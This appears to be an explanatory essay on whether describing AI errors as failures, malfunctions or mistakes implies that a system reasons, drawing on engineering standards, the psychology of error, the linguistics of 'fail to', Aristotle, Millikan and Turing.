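# Whether calling AI errors failures or mistakes implies that the system reasons

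## What do "error", "failure", "malfunction" and "mistake" mean?

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems say that the systems fail, malfunction and make mistakes. English speakers apply some of these words to bridges, kidneys and harvests as readily as to people, but applying them to AI has started a dispute. Some hold that anyone who talks this way has conceded that the systems reason, meaning that they reach conclusions by steps that depend on the content of the premises. Others hold that the systems do not reason and therefore cannot make mistakes. The dispute belongs partly to the philosophy of language, because it concerns what a speaker commits to by choosing a word. It also belongs to the philosophy of mind, where the thermostat, which the computer scientist John McCarthy brought into the discussion in the 1970s, became the standard example of a mindless device that can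 be wrong.

An exchange from 2020 helps to distinguish these words. Someone asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, how many eyes their foot had, and the reply was that it had two. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) reprints the exchange, which also includes the answers that a spider has eight eyes and a blade of grass has one. The model is long out of date, but its answer about the foot is a convenient example because it is short and plainly false.

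Calling the answer an error means only that it departs from a standard of correctness. Feet have no eyes, and the answer gave two. The label doesn't depend on anything else about GPT-3, and the same sentence would also be an error if it appeared in a textbook because of a misprint.

Something fails when it does not do what somebody requires or expects of it, so calling GPT-3's answer a "failure" assumes that GPT-3 was supposed to answer truthfully. If a user had wanted silly replies for a children's game, the same answer would still be false, but it would not be a failure.

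A malfunction, in the narrow sense, is a failure that happens because something in the device does not work as it should. A false answer alone cannot establish a malfunction, so one would have to examine the program, or the computer that ran it, and find the fault.

When people say that someone made a "mistake", they mean that the error lies in a wrong belief, judgement or plan. If the word means the same thing when applied to GPT-3's answer, the speaker is claiming that GPT-3 believed feet have eyes, or drew a wrong conclusion about feet. "Mistake" is the only description of the answer that seems to imply a thinker, and whether it does is disputed.

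A system can also fail or malfunction without giving a wrong answer. A server that crashes before it returns any text has failed without producing a false statement. A computer with a damaged memory chip is malfunctioning, but it may still happen to give the right answer.

Writers on AI seldom distinguish between "error", "failure", "malfunction" and "mistake". Chanda and Banerjee define an AI failure as any inappropriate behaviour of the system, judged against the objectives of its design. They trace failures to errors of omission and commission in design, development and deployment, which makes the errors the developers' own. But they also write that a traffic-camera system in China "made a mistake" when it classed a driver scratching his face as holding a phone, and in a footnote they credit neural networks with "complicated reasoning". A reader could not tell from the wording whether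 they mean to claim that the machine thinks or are varying their vocabulary.

### The engineering definitions

Engineers have tried to agree on what these words mean. The fullest attempt for software is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), a dictionary numbered 24765. It gives "error" three senses: a "human action that produces an incorrect result"; the difference between a computed, observed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one; and an erroneous state of the system. Only the first involves a person. In the second sense, the error in the foot answer is two eyes.

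A fault, or bug, is an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program, or a defect in a piece of hardware. A failure occurs when a system can no longer do something required of it, or cannot stay within limits specified beforehand. The term can also mean an externally visible deviation from the specification.

Suppose a programmer misreads a requirement for a billing system, which is an error in the human sense. The misreading leaves a wrong line in the code, which is a fault. The fault may have no effect for years, because the line runs only when a customer pays in a foreign currency. When one does, the computer's memory holds a wrong total, which is an erroneous state. The invoice then goes out with the wrong sum, which is a failure. If the sum is wrong by 40 euros, that difference is also an error, in the numerical sense. These different senses of "error" explain why the dictionary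 describes a fault as both the manifestation of an error and a possible cause of one.

No step in this chain requires the billing system to think. The dictionary's example of a partial failure involves an even simpler system, a traffic light that keeps alternating between red and green after its yellow light fails.

The entry for "mistake" has the same wording as the human sense of "error". According to a note, specialists in fault tolerance, the design of systems that keep working despite defects, use "mistake" for the human action, "fault" for its manifestation in hardware or software, "failure" for the result of the fault, and "error" for the amount by which the result is incorrect. Under this convention GPT-3 cannot make a mistake, but neither could a machine that reasoned better than any person, because the convention stipulates that only humans make mistakes. It therefore doesn't support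 the argument that AI systems make no mistakes because they do not reason.

ISO/IEC/IEEE have no entry for "malfunction", but *Electropedia*, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), does. Its entry *malfunction* (2013) covers any situation in which electrical equipment does not perform its intended function. The possible causes include a broken component, a disturbed power supply, condensation and "design error or deficiency (e.g. software errors)". This is much wider than the narrow sense above, because a badly designed program can malfunction in the IEC's sense even if it runs exactly as written and no part of it has broken.

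Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, also warns that "failure", "error" and "fault" lack consistent meanings across standards and domains, and adopts the ISO/IEC/IEEE definitions to keep its usage consistent. For example, standards differ on whether a fault causes a failure or results from one. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definitions, a fault can cause a failure. In the IEC's Electropedia, a failure is a "loss of ability to perform as required", an event that results in a fault, and the entry for *fault* (2015) describes a fault as an inability to perform "due to an internal state". When a motor burns out, the burning out is the failure in this second sense, and the motor's condition afterwards is the fault. This order suits software less well, because a bug is usually present from the start. The IEC allows for this in a note that a fault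 may also result from a deficiency in specification or design.

Other differences decide whether the foot answer counts as a failure at all:

- Electropedia's *failure* (2020) defines the term as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and a note states that the concept does not apply to items consisting of software only. The likely reason is that software does not wear out. A language model, taken apart from the computers that run it, is a program and a file of numbers, so in this sense it could never fail, whatever it answered.
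- The functional-safety standard IEC 61508-4, in the wording that the OPC Foundation reproduces, adds operation "in any way other than as required". GPT-3 need not have lost any ability to fall under this clause. It is enough that somebody required true answers.
- SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, a page from a handbook for systems engineers, sets three definitions side by side. In one of them it is a failure if any part of an item does not perform as its specification requires.

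Khlaaf distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic software failures. Hardware components fail at random, for instance because of radiation, and engineers can measure how often. Software failures come from the design, and their cause remains until somebody changes the design. She argues that methods built for random failures therefore suit AI systems badly. "It failed" can mean that something broke or that the design was inadequate from the start, and neither meaning implies that the system reasons.

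### The psychology of human error

Psychologists use some of the same words to explain how competent people come to do the wrong thing. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as the error that occurs when a person does something unintended. Holleis (2009), in *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, a set of lecture slides that draws on Norman, distinguishes slips, in which the goal is appropriate but the action is wrong, from mistakes, which come from a wrong goal, a wrong conclusion or an overgeneralization.

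The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the psychologist James Reason's complaint that dictionaries define "error" in a circle, through "mistake", "fault" and "defect" and back to "error". Reason instead defined an error as an occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities does not achieve its intended outcome, for reasons other than chance.

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts cases by intention. If the person had no prior intention to act, the event was an involuntary action or "automatism rather than an error". If there was an intention but the actions did not go as planned, the person committed a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If the actions went as planned but missed their goal, the plan was probably at fault, and the error is a mistake. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams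 for 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust a kidney patient's dose has made a mistake, as has a junior doctor who does not know that the dose needs adjusting.

A slip or lapse is a failure of execution or storage, whether or not the plan was adequate, according to the 1990 wording quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course. The usual summary, that a slip is a good plan badly carried out and a mistake is a bad plan carried out as intended, is therefore slightly too simple, because it leaves out slips made while carrying out a bad plan.

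The physician's misplaced decimal point is a mistake under the ISO/IEC/IEEE engineering dictionary's definition, because it is a human action with an incorrect result, but not under Reason's, because the physician knew the right dose. Electropedia's definition of *human error* (2015) does not make this distinction. It covers any discrepancy between what a person did or omitted and what was intended or required, and its examples include miscalculating and misreading a value.

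GPT-3's answer fits the psychological scheme awkwardly. It looks like an overgeneralization from animals with two eyes to anything one can ask the question about, and overgeneralization is on Holleis's list of mistakes. But Reason's procedure begins with intention, so if GPT-3 had none, the scheme doesn't count its answer as an error of any kind, not even a slip. That would be a strange conclusion to draw about machines, since the answer is false. It is more sensible to conclude that the scheme was meant for classifying the actions of people, whose intentions Reason could take for granted.

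### How a thermostat works, and how a language model produces text

Much of the argument about failure words compares a very simple device with a very complicated one.

A thermostat has a set value r, say 20 degrees, and a sensor that gives a reading y, say 18. It acts on the difference e = r − y, here 2 degrees, which control engineers call the error. A common design switches the heating on when e rises above half a degree, switches it off when e falls below minus half a degree, and otherwise leaves it as it was. As the room warms, y rises and e falls until the heating switches off. A cheap mechanical thermostat does this with a strip of metal that bends with temperature. It never represents e as a number, but the effect is the same.

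A working thermostat should register a large e on a cold morning, so this error is not a defect. Something has gone wrong only when the reading is wrong. Suppose sunlight falls on the sensor, so that y is 23 while the room is at 18. Then e is −3, the heating stays off, and the people in the room are cold. The thermostat has subtracted correctly, but the discrepancy that matters is the 5 degrees between the reading and the room, which the device cannot detect without a second sensor. Electropedia's definition of *error* (2024) covers both quantities because it includes a discrepancy from the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". The control engineer's e is the discrepancy from the specified value, and the 5 degrees are the discrepancy from the true one. If the owner required 20 degrees, the cold room is also a failure. It would be a malfunction in the narrow sense if a stuck-open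 switch had caused it.

A language model works on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network puts these lists through many layers of arithmetic in which the decisive quantities are its weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The result is a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

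p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. After the words "Your foot has", the token for "two" had a high enough probability for the software to pick it. The software produced the answer that a spider has eight eyes in the same way.

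The weights come from training. A procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in a sample of text, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. This reduces a quantity that developers call the loss. The loss is a kind of error signal, but it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text, and the text may be false. Later rounds of training use other signals, such as people's ratings of answers or automatic checks of a calculation. Ordinary use after training does not change the weights.

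So the step that produced "two" did not compare the answer with a foot. Many current systems also write intermediate text before the answer, called a chain of thought, or run searches and program code. The results can lead to a corrected answer, but each token still comes from the same kind of computation.

### Two opposed arguments

The first argument is that anyone who says the system fails has granted that it reasons. The second is that the system cannot make mistakes because it does not reason. The arguments reach opposite conclusions, but both depend on the premise that only something that reasons can fail.

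Both arguments share the premise that if a system fails, it reasons. For now, "fails" includes making mistakes. The first argument adds that the system fails and concludes that it reasons. The second adds that the system doesn't reason and concludes that it doesn't fail. Both are valid, so anyone who accepts the premise can only choose between them by asking whether it is more certain that the system fails or that it doesn't reason. Anyone who rejects the premise can say that GPT-3 failed and leave open whether it reasons.

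The first argument concludes that a speaker who says an AI system failed has granted that it reasons. Even if only reasoners can fail, a speaker who doesn't believe this hasn't granted that the system reasons, unless the word "fail" itself implies it. Whether it does is a question for linguistic tests of what a sentence takes for granted.

Letting F cover mistakes also hides a switch from "failure" to "mistake". The traffic light refutes the premise if "failure" has its engineering sense, because its yellow light can fail and nobody supposes that a traffic light reasons. The premise is much more plausible when it is about mistakes, since on Reason's account a mistake needs a plan and an intention, and a person normally arrives at a plan by some kind of reasoning. A critic who hears "the system failed", repeats it as "the system made a mistake" and concludes that the system must reason has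 started by replacing the speaker's claim with a stronger one.

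## Does saying that a system failed imply that it reasons?

Linguists use "presupposition" for something a speaker takes for granted without stating it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), someone who says that China has stopped stockpiling metals states that the stockpiling is over and takes for granted that it used to happen. If "the model failed to find the bug" presupposed that the model reasons, people who talk about AI failures would be conceding more than they intend.

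To find what a sentence presupposes, linguists change it so that the speaker no longer asserts it. They can turn "China has stopped stockpiling metals" into a denial (China has not stopped stockpiling metals), a question (has China stopped?) or a condition (if China has stopped, prices will fall). In all three cases, the speaker still assumes that China used to stockpile metals. None of the three implies that the stockpiling is over, so that is an ordinary entailment, something that must be true if the original sentence is true. Linguists try several changes because some inferences survive denial and little else. For example, a person who says that a pie isn't tasty has presumably tried it, but a person who asks whether it is tasty presumably hasn't.

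Hearers also guess at things the speaker hasn't said. If someone says that the knave stole most of the tarts, they gather that he left some, but the speaker can add that in fact he stole them all. Linguists call such a guess a conversational implicature. A speaker cannot so easily take back an entailment or a presupposition of a plain assertion. For example, "the knave stole most of the tarts, but there was no knave" makes no sense. A speaker can withdraw a presupposition under a denial or a question, as when someone answers that it certainly wasn't the knave, because there is no knave here.

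Philosophers disagree about what presupposition is. On a definition that goes back to Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson, one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. Robert Stalnaker held that speakers presuppose things, and that a sentence's presuppositions are what a speaker would normally expect listeners to accept already. In *The Logic of English Predicate Complement Constructions* (1971), the linguist Lauri Karttunen gave a working definition close to the wording of the first argument, on which P presupposes Q if anyone who asserts, denies or questions P ought to believe Q. He thought it rather unsuccessful, but it is good enough for asking what speakers grant.

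### What "fail to" takes for granted

Karttunen studied a class of verbs that he called implicative. If Sam managed to solve the problem, he solved it, and if he did not manage to, he did not solve it. With v for the verb and S for the event, the two rules are:

v(S) → S and ¬v(S) → ¬S

"Fail" works the other way round:

v(S) → ¬S and ¬v(S) → S

Saying that a prisoner failed to escape entails that the prisoner did not escape, since denying that the prisoner failed to escape means that the prisoner did.

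Karttunen denied that "managed to kiss Mary" is equivalent to "kissed Mary", although the rules for "manage" would make them equivalent if read as ordinary logic. A man who never went near Mary did not kiss her, but it would be odd to say that he did not manage to, because that suggests he tried. Karttunen also held that one sense of "fail" is equivalent to "not succeed". If this were the only sense, "the model failed to find the bug" would presuppose that the model tried. That would give the first argument only limited support, since a wasp tries to get out through a closed window and few people would say that it reasons.

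However, "fail to" also has a sense that doesn't imply an attempt. *Failing without trying*, by the linguist Mackenzie, examines more than 12,000 occurrences of "fail to" and "failure to" in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. It builds on Talmy Givón's 1973 observation that the verb often involves no attempt. A bomb that failed to explode was not trying to explode. English speakers can also say that it failed to rain, where "it" doesn't refer to anything that could try. In such sentences "fail to" means almost the same as "not". Mackenzie's *English fail to as a periphrastic negative* makes the same distinction between a sense that presupposes an active attempt and one that does not.

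"Fail to" is more often used without implying an attempt. In *Lexical bleaching of the verbal construction fail to x*, Stopar (2017) classified 150 sentences from each of three collections. No attempt was involved in 67 per cent of the sentences from the British corpus, 73 per cent from an American one and 90 per cent from European Union legislation. More than three quarters of the subjects in each sample were animate, though Stopar counted companies and states as animate. So even when the subject is able to try, "fail to" often leaves open whether it did. For example, a member state that fails to comply with a condition may never have thought about it.

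Stopar also found that inanimate subjects occurred only in the sense without an attempt. This can't settle what people mean when the subject is a language model, because Stopar defines the other sense as requiring a subject that can make an attempt, and whether a model can is part of the dispute. One sentence from the legislation, about financial supervision that "failed to anticipate" adverse developments, comes close to this case. Slovenian translators have to choose between "did not" and "did not succeed in", and this one chose the second, although supervision is an activity and only the people who carry it out can try. Somebody translating "the model failed to find the bug" would face the same choice and couldn't tell from the English sentence which to use.

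Even "manage", the verb that seems most plainly to involve effort, can be used when there was none. Nadathur (2023), in *Causal semantics for implicative verbs*, collected examples from the internet in which people managed to do things easily, unintentionally or, in the case of two musicians who won a country music award, without even trying. Nadathur proposes that implicative verbs, including "fail", presuppose only a possible obstacle, and that overcoming it is both necessary and sufficient for the result. On this proposal, saying that the model failed would mean that an obstacle, such as the length of the program, stood between the model and the bug, and that the model did not overcome it. Van Leusen, in *The Accommodation Potential of Implicative Verbs*, likewise observes that the presuppositions of implicative verbs vary much more than those of verbs such as "know". It would therefore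 be rash to assume that every use implies an attempt.

If "fail to" doesn't require trying, it may still require an expectation. Luzón Marco (1999), in *Corpus analysis and pragmatics*, concluded that speakers use it to deny an expectation. Juhani Rudanko, whose work Mackenzie discusses, suspected the same and predicted that people would avoid saying that a remark "failed to upset" someone if nobody had expected it to. Mackenzie found counterexamples, including one about a woman who had no idea how to solve a problem and failed to solve it.

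But "expect" can mean either predict or require. A teacher may expect homework from a pupil, in the sense of requiring it, while predicting that the pupil won't hand it in. Similarly, nobody predicted that the woman would solve the problem, but she was supposed to solve it. Mackenzie's example is therefore evidence against the view that "fail to" presupposes a prediction, but the phrase may still presuppose a requirement or a wish. The verbs that follow it suggest that it does. In the British corpus, "find" and "win" follow "fail to" 413 times, while "lose" follows it only twice, once about weight and once about egoism, both things people usually want to lose.

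Mackenzie attributes the expectation to the circumstances in which people use negative sentences in general. "They did not reach the summit" also contradicts the expectation of a hearer who thought the climbers would get there. If this is right, the expectation is not part of the meaning of "fail". But on either account, the expectation belongs to the speakers or to somebody they have in mind, not to the bomb.

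### Five sentences

"The brakes failed" has no infinitive after the verb, so the analysis of "fail to" does not automatically apply, but the tests give a similar result. A speaker who denies the sentence, turns it into a question or puts it in an if-clause still assumes that there were brakes and that they had a job to do. The assumption is easier to notice when the subject has no obvious job. If someone says that a pebble failed, or that it did not fail, the natural response is to ask what it was supposed to do. Both sentences make sense once the speaker explains that the pebble was holding a door open.

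"The seed failed to germinate" entails that the seed did not germinate. Someone who says it also assumes that germinating is what seeds are for, or at least what gardeners want from them, and so does someone who asks whether the seed failed. In "The model failed to find the bug," the phrase "the bug" presupposes that the program has one, which is easy to miss because it has nothing to do with the model. A speaker may also mean that the model tried, but the words don't require it.

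"The model misjudged the question" does entail something about the model's thinking, namely that it made a judgement, since one cannot judge wrongly without judging. The sentence also seems to presuppose that judgement, because people would usually understand "the model didn't misjudge the question" to mean that it judged correctly. The evidence for the presupposition is weaker, because "no, it never received the question" is a good answer to someone who asks whether the model misjudged it. It is also uncertain whether every judgement involves reasoning, since people judge distances at a glance.

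"The model reasoned badly" is the clearest example of a criticism that implies reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists adverbs of manner among the expressions that trigger presuppositions. Saying that Jamie did or did not duck quickly behind the wall presupposes that Jamie ducked. Similarly, asking whether the model reasoned badly presupposes that it reasoned. Hearers who do not object to a presupposition tend to accept it, which linguists call accommodation. People discussing whether a model reasoned well or badly can therefore all come to accept that it reasoned, although nobody has argued for this.

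The last column of the table shows the result of the test for guesses, which is whether a speaker can add "and it does not reason" without contradiction. The entries are based on ordinary judgements about English.

| Sentence | What it entails | What it takes for granted | Can the speaker add that the thing does not reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes failed | They did not work as required | There were brakes, and they had a job to do | Yes |
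| The seed failed to germinate | It did not germinate | There was a seed; probably also that somebody wanted or expected it to germinate | Yes |
| The model failed to find the bug | It did not find the bug | There was a bug; probably also that somebody wanted it found; an attempt in one sense of "fail to" only | Yes |
| The model misjudged the question | It judged the question wrongly | There was a question, and usually that the model judged it in some way | Only if judging does not require reasoning |
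| The model reasoned badly | Its reasoning was poor | The model reasoned | No |

### Two readings of "it fails at reasoning"

Suppose a user tells a model that every key in a drawer is brass and that a certain key is steel, then asks whether the steel key is in the drawer. The model answers yes, and a critic says that it fails at reasoning. The critic may mean that the model drew the wrong conclusion from what the user told it, which presupposes that the model reasons. But the critic may instead be denying that the model reasons. On this reading, the model drew no conclusion and produced "yes" because similar exchanges in its training text usually go that way, although the question called for reasoning.

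A critic who means that there was no reasoning can use a different construction and say "The model fails to reason." This entails, by Karttunen's rule for "fail", that the model does not reason, so it is a mistake to read the sentence as conceding that it does.

"Fails at reasoning" is harder to interpret. Mackenzie mentions that the people Rudanko consulted resisted "fail at" before an "-ing" verb, and adds that such constructions, so far as they are acceptable, seem to keep the sense of an unsuccessful attempt. This somewhat supports the reading "reasons badly", but not decisively, because an unsuccessful attempt at juggling may involve no juggling. "Reasoning" can also name a type of task, as in "fails at arithmetic", and then the phrase means only that the results are bad. In practice, one has to ask the critic which meaning was intended.

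Saying that a model does not reason where it should means more than saying that it does not reason. Aristotle drew the relevant distinction in the *Categories*, where he explains that we call an animal toothless or blind only if it lacks teeth or sight at a time when it would naturally have them. Such a lack is a privation. A stone's lack of sight is a mere absence, and nobody calls a stone blind, because stones are not the kind of thing that sees.

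A privation is the lack of something that a thing ought to have by some standard. The thing may lack it entirely, as a completely blind man lacks sight. If a model's lack of reasoning is a privation, there must be a standard by which the model ought to reason. But the model need not have any reasoning process, and on this reading it has none.

Aristotle took the standard for what a thing ought to have from nature. In the *Metaphysics* he adds that a blind man lacks sight by comparison with what is natural for him, and a mole by comparison with animals in general. A language model has no nature of this kind, so its standard must come from elsewhere, such as a developer's advertising it for solving logic problems. Explaining what sets such standards is a matter for theories of function, but a calculator shows how they work. If it is sold as able to compute square roots and cannot, it lacks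 something it ought to have. If the same calculator is sold only for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, it lacks square roots only in the way a stone lacks sight.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The first argument concerns what a speaker has granted:

1. The speaker says that the system failed.
2. Anyone who says that something failed has granted that it reasons.
3. Therefore the speaker has granted that the system reasons.

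The second argument concerns what the system can do:

1. The system does not reason.
2. Only something that reasons can fail.
3. Therefore the system cannot fail.

The tests undermine the claim that anyone who says that something failed has granted that it reasons, because they show that "failed" neither entails nor presupposes reasoning. It doesn't entail reasoning because a person can say without contradiction that the model failed to find the bug and does not reason at all. It doesn't presuppose reasoning because negating the sentence, turning it into a question or putting it in an if-clause leaves no implication that the model reasons. At most, a hearer might guess that it does, and the speaker can correct that guess. Experiments would be needed to find out how often readers make this guess.

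Brakes and seeds can fail even though they don't reason, as the traffic light did, so failing doesn't require reasoning. The tests alone cannot show this, because the claim that only something that reasons can fail is about things rather than words. "This is water" doesn't mention hydrogen, for example, yet nothing is water without it. It would be strange to reply that brakes fail only in a loose sense, since engineering standards define "failure" specifically for equipment such as brakes.

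Both arguments look better if "reason badly" replaces "fail". Anyone who says the model reasoned badly has granted that it reasons, though they may be wrong about that. And a system that does not reason cannot reason badly, but it can still give false answers and miss bugs.

### Is the standard itself one for reasoners?

A defender of either argument can concede that brakes and seeds fail without reasoning and still have a good reply. The defender can narrow the premise to the claim that only something that reasons can fail at a task that calls for reasoning. Seeds aren't given such tasks, but a model may be asked to find a bug. Programmers find bugs by reading code, working out what each line does and inferring where the result goes wrong, and the standard by which a model fails at the task comes from them. On this view, anyone who holds the model to that standard already treats it as a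 reasoner, much as anyone who blames a man for breaking his promise treats him as someone who can keep promises.

The reply fails because a standard can apply to things unlike those for which people first devised it. Pupils learned to multiply long before pocket calculators existed, but a calculator that shows 54 for 7 × 8 fails by the same standard as a pupil who writes 54. Programmers also use simple programs that check code against a fixed list of suspicious patterns, such as a variable used before it has a value. If a checker misses an instance of a pattern on its list, it has failed to find the bug. In both examples the standard concerns the result, so a device can meet or miss it by any method.

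Some standards concern how a model reaches its answer. A user may want a model to work out an answer instead of recalling it from its training text. A model that recalls the answer fails by this standard because it did not reason. Standards that demand reasoning therefore give the least support to the claim that failure implies reasoning, since the easiest way to fall short of them is not to reason.

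The defender can appeal to Aristotle, who spoke of privation only in things capable of having what they lack. If a model's lack of reasoning is a privation, then it seems that the model must at least be capable of reasoning. This argument has some merit, because demanding reasoning from a thing known to be incapable of it would be pointless, and people who complain that a model does not reason often believe that this model, or a better one, could. But being able to reason is not the same as reasoning, and failure doesn't require even the ability. A bridge built too weak for the lorries it is supposed to carry was never able to carry them, but it still fails when it collapses under the first one. A speaker who says that a model failed to reason grants, at most, that it was sensible to ask the model to reason.

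The reply is strongest against people who use words other than "failed". Someone who literally means that a model jumped to a conclusion, or had no good reason for its answer, is treating the model as a reasoner, because they are judging the answer as a conclusion the model drew from grounds. The case is less clear when someone reads a model's chain of thought and objects that the third line does not follow from the second. That objection criticizes the text, since a written proof can have a gap regardless of who or what produced it. It also criticizes the model's reasoning only if the written steps were related to how the model reached its answer.

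## Is a false answer from a language model a malfunction?

A bridge can fail without thinking, but something must determine what it is supposed to do, such as carry lorries. It is less obvious what a language model is supposed to do, because the people who train, sell and use it want different things from it.

### Where "supposed to" comes from

The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave an influential answer in the 1980s. On her account, a thing's proper function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts exist today because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept those ancestors alive long enough to have children. Hearts also thump, but the thumping doesn't explain why hearts exist, so it isn't their function. A heart too diseased to pump is still supposed to pump because it descends from hearts that did, so it is malfunctioning even though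 it has no wishes or beliefs.

A thing can have a proper function that it rarely performs. Most sperm cells never fertilize an egg, but fertilizing an egg is their function. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, quote Millikan's remark that members of a function category "can always be defective", and add that whether a thing is defective depends on what it can do, not on what it did once. An anti-aircraft missile in perfect order may miss its target. It is defective only if it cannot hit the kind of aircraft its engineers designed it to hit.

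Artefacts get their functions from people. A screwdriver is for turning screws because somebody designed it for that. If someone tries to hold a door open with a telephone that is too light, Floridi and colleagues would not call the telephone a malfunctioning doorstop, because neither its designer nor common usage made it a doorstop. Because common usage counts, users can give an artefact a function its designer never planned. If enough people get facts from a program that continues text, supplying facts may become one of its functions.

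Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), pointed out that a machine's physical behaviour alone doesn't determine when it malfunctions. Suppose a gear in an adding machine slips whenever a sum passes 999, so that the machine shows 3 for 600 + 403. Someone who wants sums would call this a malfunction, but the designer may have made the gear slip on purpose, to build a counter that starts again from zero after 999. The two people could agree about how every gear moves and still disagree about whether the machine works properly. Kripke concluded that one can say when a machine malfunctions only by referring to the program its designer intended.

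Millikan would consider a machine's history as well as its designer's intentions, but she would agree that its present state is not enough to determine whether it has malfunctioned. This also applies to language models. Someone who understood every weight in GPT-3 could predict that it would say a foot has two eyes, but they could not tell from the weights whether it was supposed to give a true answer, a funny one or merely a likely one.

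### Turing's two kinds of error

The claim that machines cannot make mistakes is much older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) listed it among the things people said about machines, along with claims that they would never fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to find out which is which.

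Turing first took the claim that machines cannot make mistakes to mean that a machine would give itself away in the imitation game by never getting a sum wrong. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately give some wrong answers. One sample answer in his paper gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. If a machine gave that answer in the game, its arithmetic would be wrong, but it would be working as its programmers intended. Turing thought a mechanical fault in such a machine would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of what sort of mistake to make.

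Alan Turing thought the claim that machines cannot make mistakes depends on confusing two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that follow their rules by definition. An abstract machine cannot commit an error of functioning, so in this sense machines never make mistakes. An error of conclusion happens when people attach a meaning to a machine's output and that meaning is false. Even an abstract machine can commit this kind of error, for instance by repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

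GPT-3's answer about the foot is an error of conclusion, and there is no reason to suspect an error of functioning. Despite its name, an error of conclusion, as Turing defines it, doesn't require the machine to have concluded anything. The machine that types "0 = 1" has not inferred it from anything. His distinction therefore answers people who say that a system that doesn't reason can't make mistakes, if by mistakes they mean errors of conclusion. They can reply that they meant more than producing a false sentence, since a misprint in a textbook is also a false sentence and nobody says that the printing press made a mistake in arithmetic. Turing showed that machines can produce falsehoods without breaking down, but he didn't show that every such falsehood is a mistake in the sense that involves a wrong belief.

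Turing's other example, which is closer to a language model, is a machine that draws general conclusions from examples, a method he called scientific induction. He said we must expect such a method to give wrong results occasionally. A machine that has recorded a thousand swans, all white, may type that all swans are white, even though no part of it is faulty and its method may be the best available.

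### Can software malfunction at all?

Philosophers have asked whether a program, as distinct from the computer that runs it, can malfunction. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classified the ways computing can go wrong and concluded that what philosophers usually call malfunction is only one of them. Fresco, Primiero and Floridi later argued that software cannot malfunction in the way that hearts and screwdrivers can.

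Floridi and colleagues distinguish dysfunction from misfunction. An artefact dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a car's starter motor with missing teeth sometimes doesn't start the car, and a cracked windscreen wiper leaves streaks. An artefact misfunctions if it does its job but also has avoidable harmful side effects. They mention a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer, and an oven that cooked well but scorched the floor because its makers had left out a heat shield. A petrol car doesn't misfunction by polluting as long as there is no comparable way of driving without pollution.

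Some argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because it cannot be less reliable than other copies unless the hardware is at fault. Suppose a programmer wants a program that multiplies x by y but writes x + y. Every copy adds correctly, so no copy is worse than the others, and the error is in the programmer's design.

A single copy cannot misfunction either, on their view, because there are no normal copies without the side effect. In 2008 an update to the game *EVE Online* contained a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the update had this defect, so no single copy misfunctioned.

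They allow that a program as a type may misfunction in a loose sense, by comparison with other programs that do the same job. If one word processor restarted whenever the user indented a line of Hebrew and another did not, the restarting would be avoidable, so one could say the first program misfunctions. But they doubt that even this is a genuine case, because it too is an error in the design or specification.

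The argument about copies applies well to a trained model. A company may run thousands of copies of the same weights, and they all compute the same probabilities from the same text, apart from small rounding differences. Two copies may still give different answers because the software often picks tokens at random, but they are equally reliable. If only one copy began to give absurd answers, an engineer would suspect a malfunction in the narrow sense, such as a damaged file or a faulty chip, and could check by running the same text on another computer. The foot answer was presumably as likely to come from any other copy of GPT-3.

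It is harder to call everything else a design error. In the multiplication example, a programmer typed the wrong sign, whereas GPT-3's weights were set by a training procedure. Its developers chose that procedure, the training text and the size of the network. A different choice might have led to a better answer about feet, and in that sense the design was inadequate. But there is no line of code that somebody should have written differently, and the developers had no specification that listed the right answer to every question.

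In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) object, even for ordinary programs, to the argument that software cannot malfunction. They say it assumes that software is self-contained and fixes the behaviour of the machine it runs on, and that modern software and computers are too complex for either to be true. A digital artefact's performance may therefore vary without any hardware failure or design error, which they think undermines the argument's conclusion. They add that there is often no single answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it. A chatbot that answers from a search result is a plausible example. If the page it found was out of date, the model's weights, the search engine and the page all contributed to the false answer, and each may have worked as its makers intended.

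Whether a false answer can be a misfunction depends on the model's function. If that function is to write fluent text, falsehoods are a side effect, and one can ask whether a comparable model avoids them. A false answer from a model meant to answer questions truthfully is not a side effect, because the model has not performed its function.

### Four things a language model might be for

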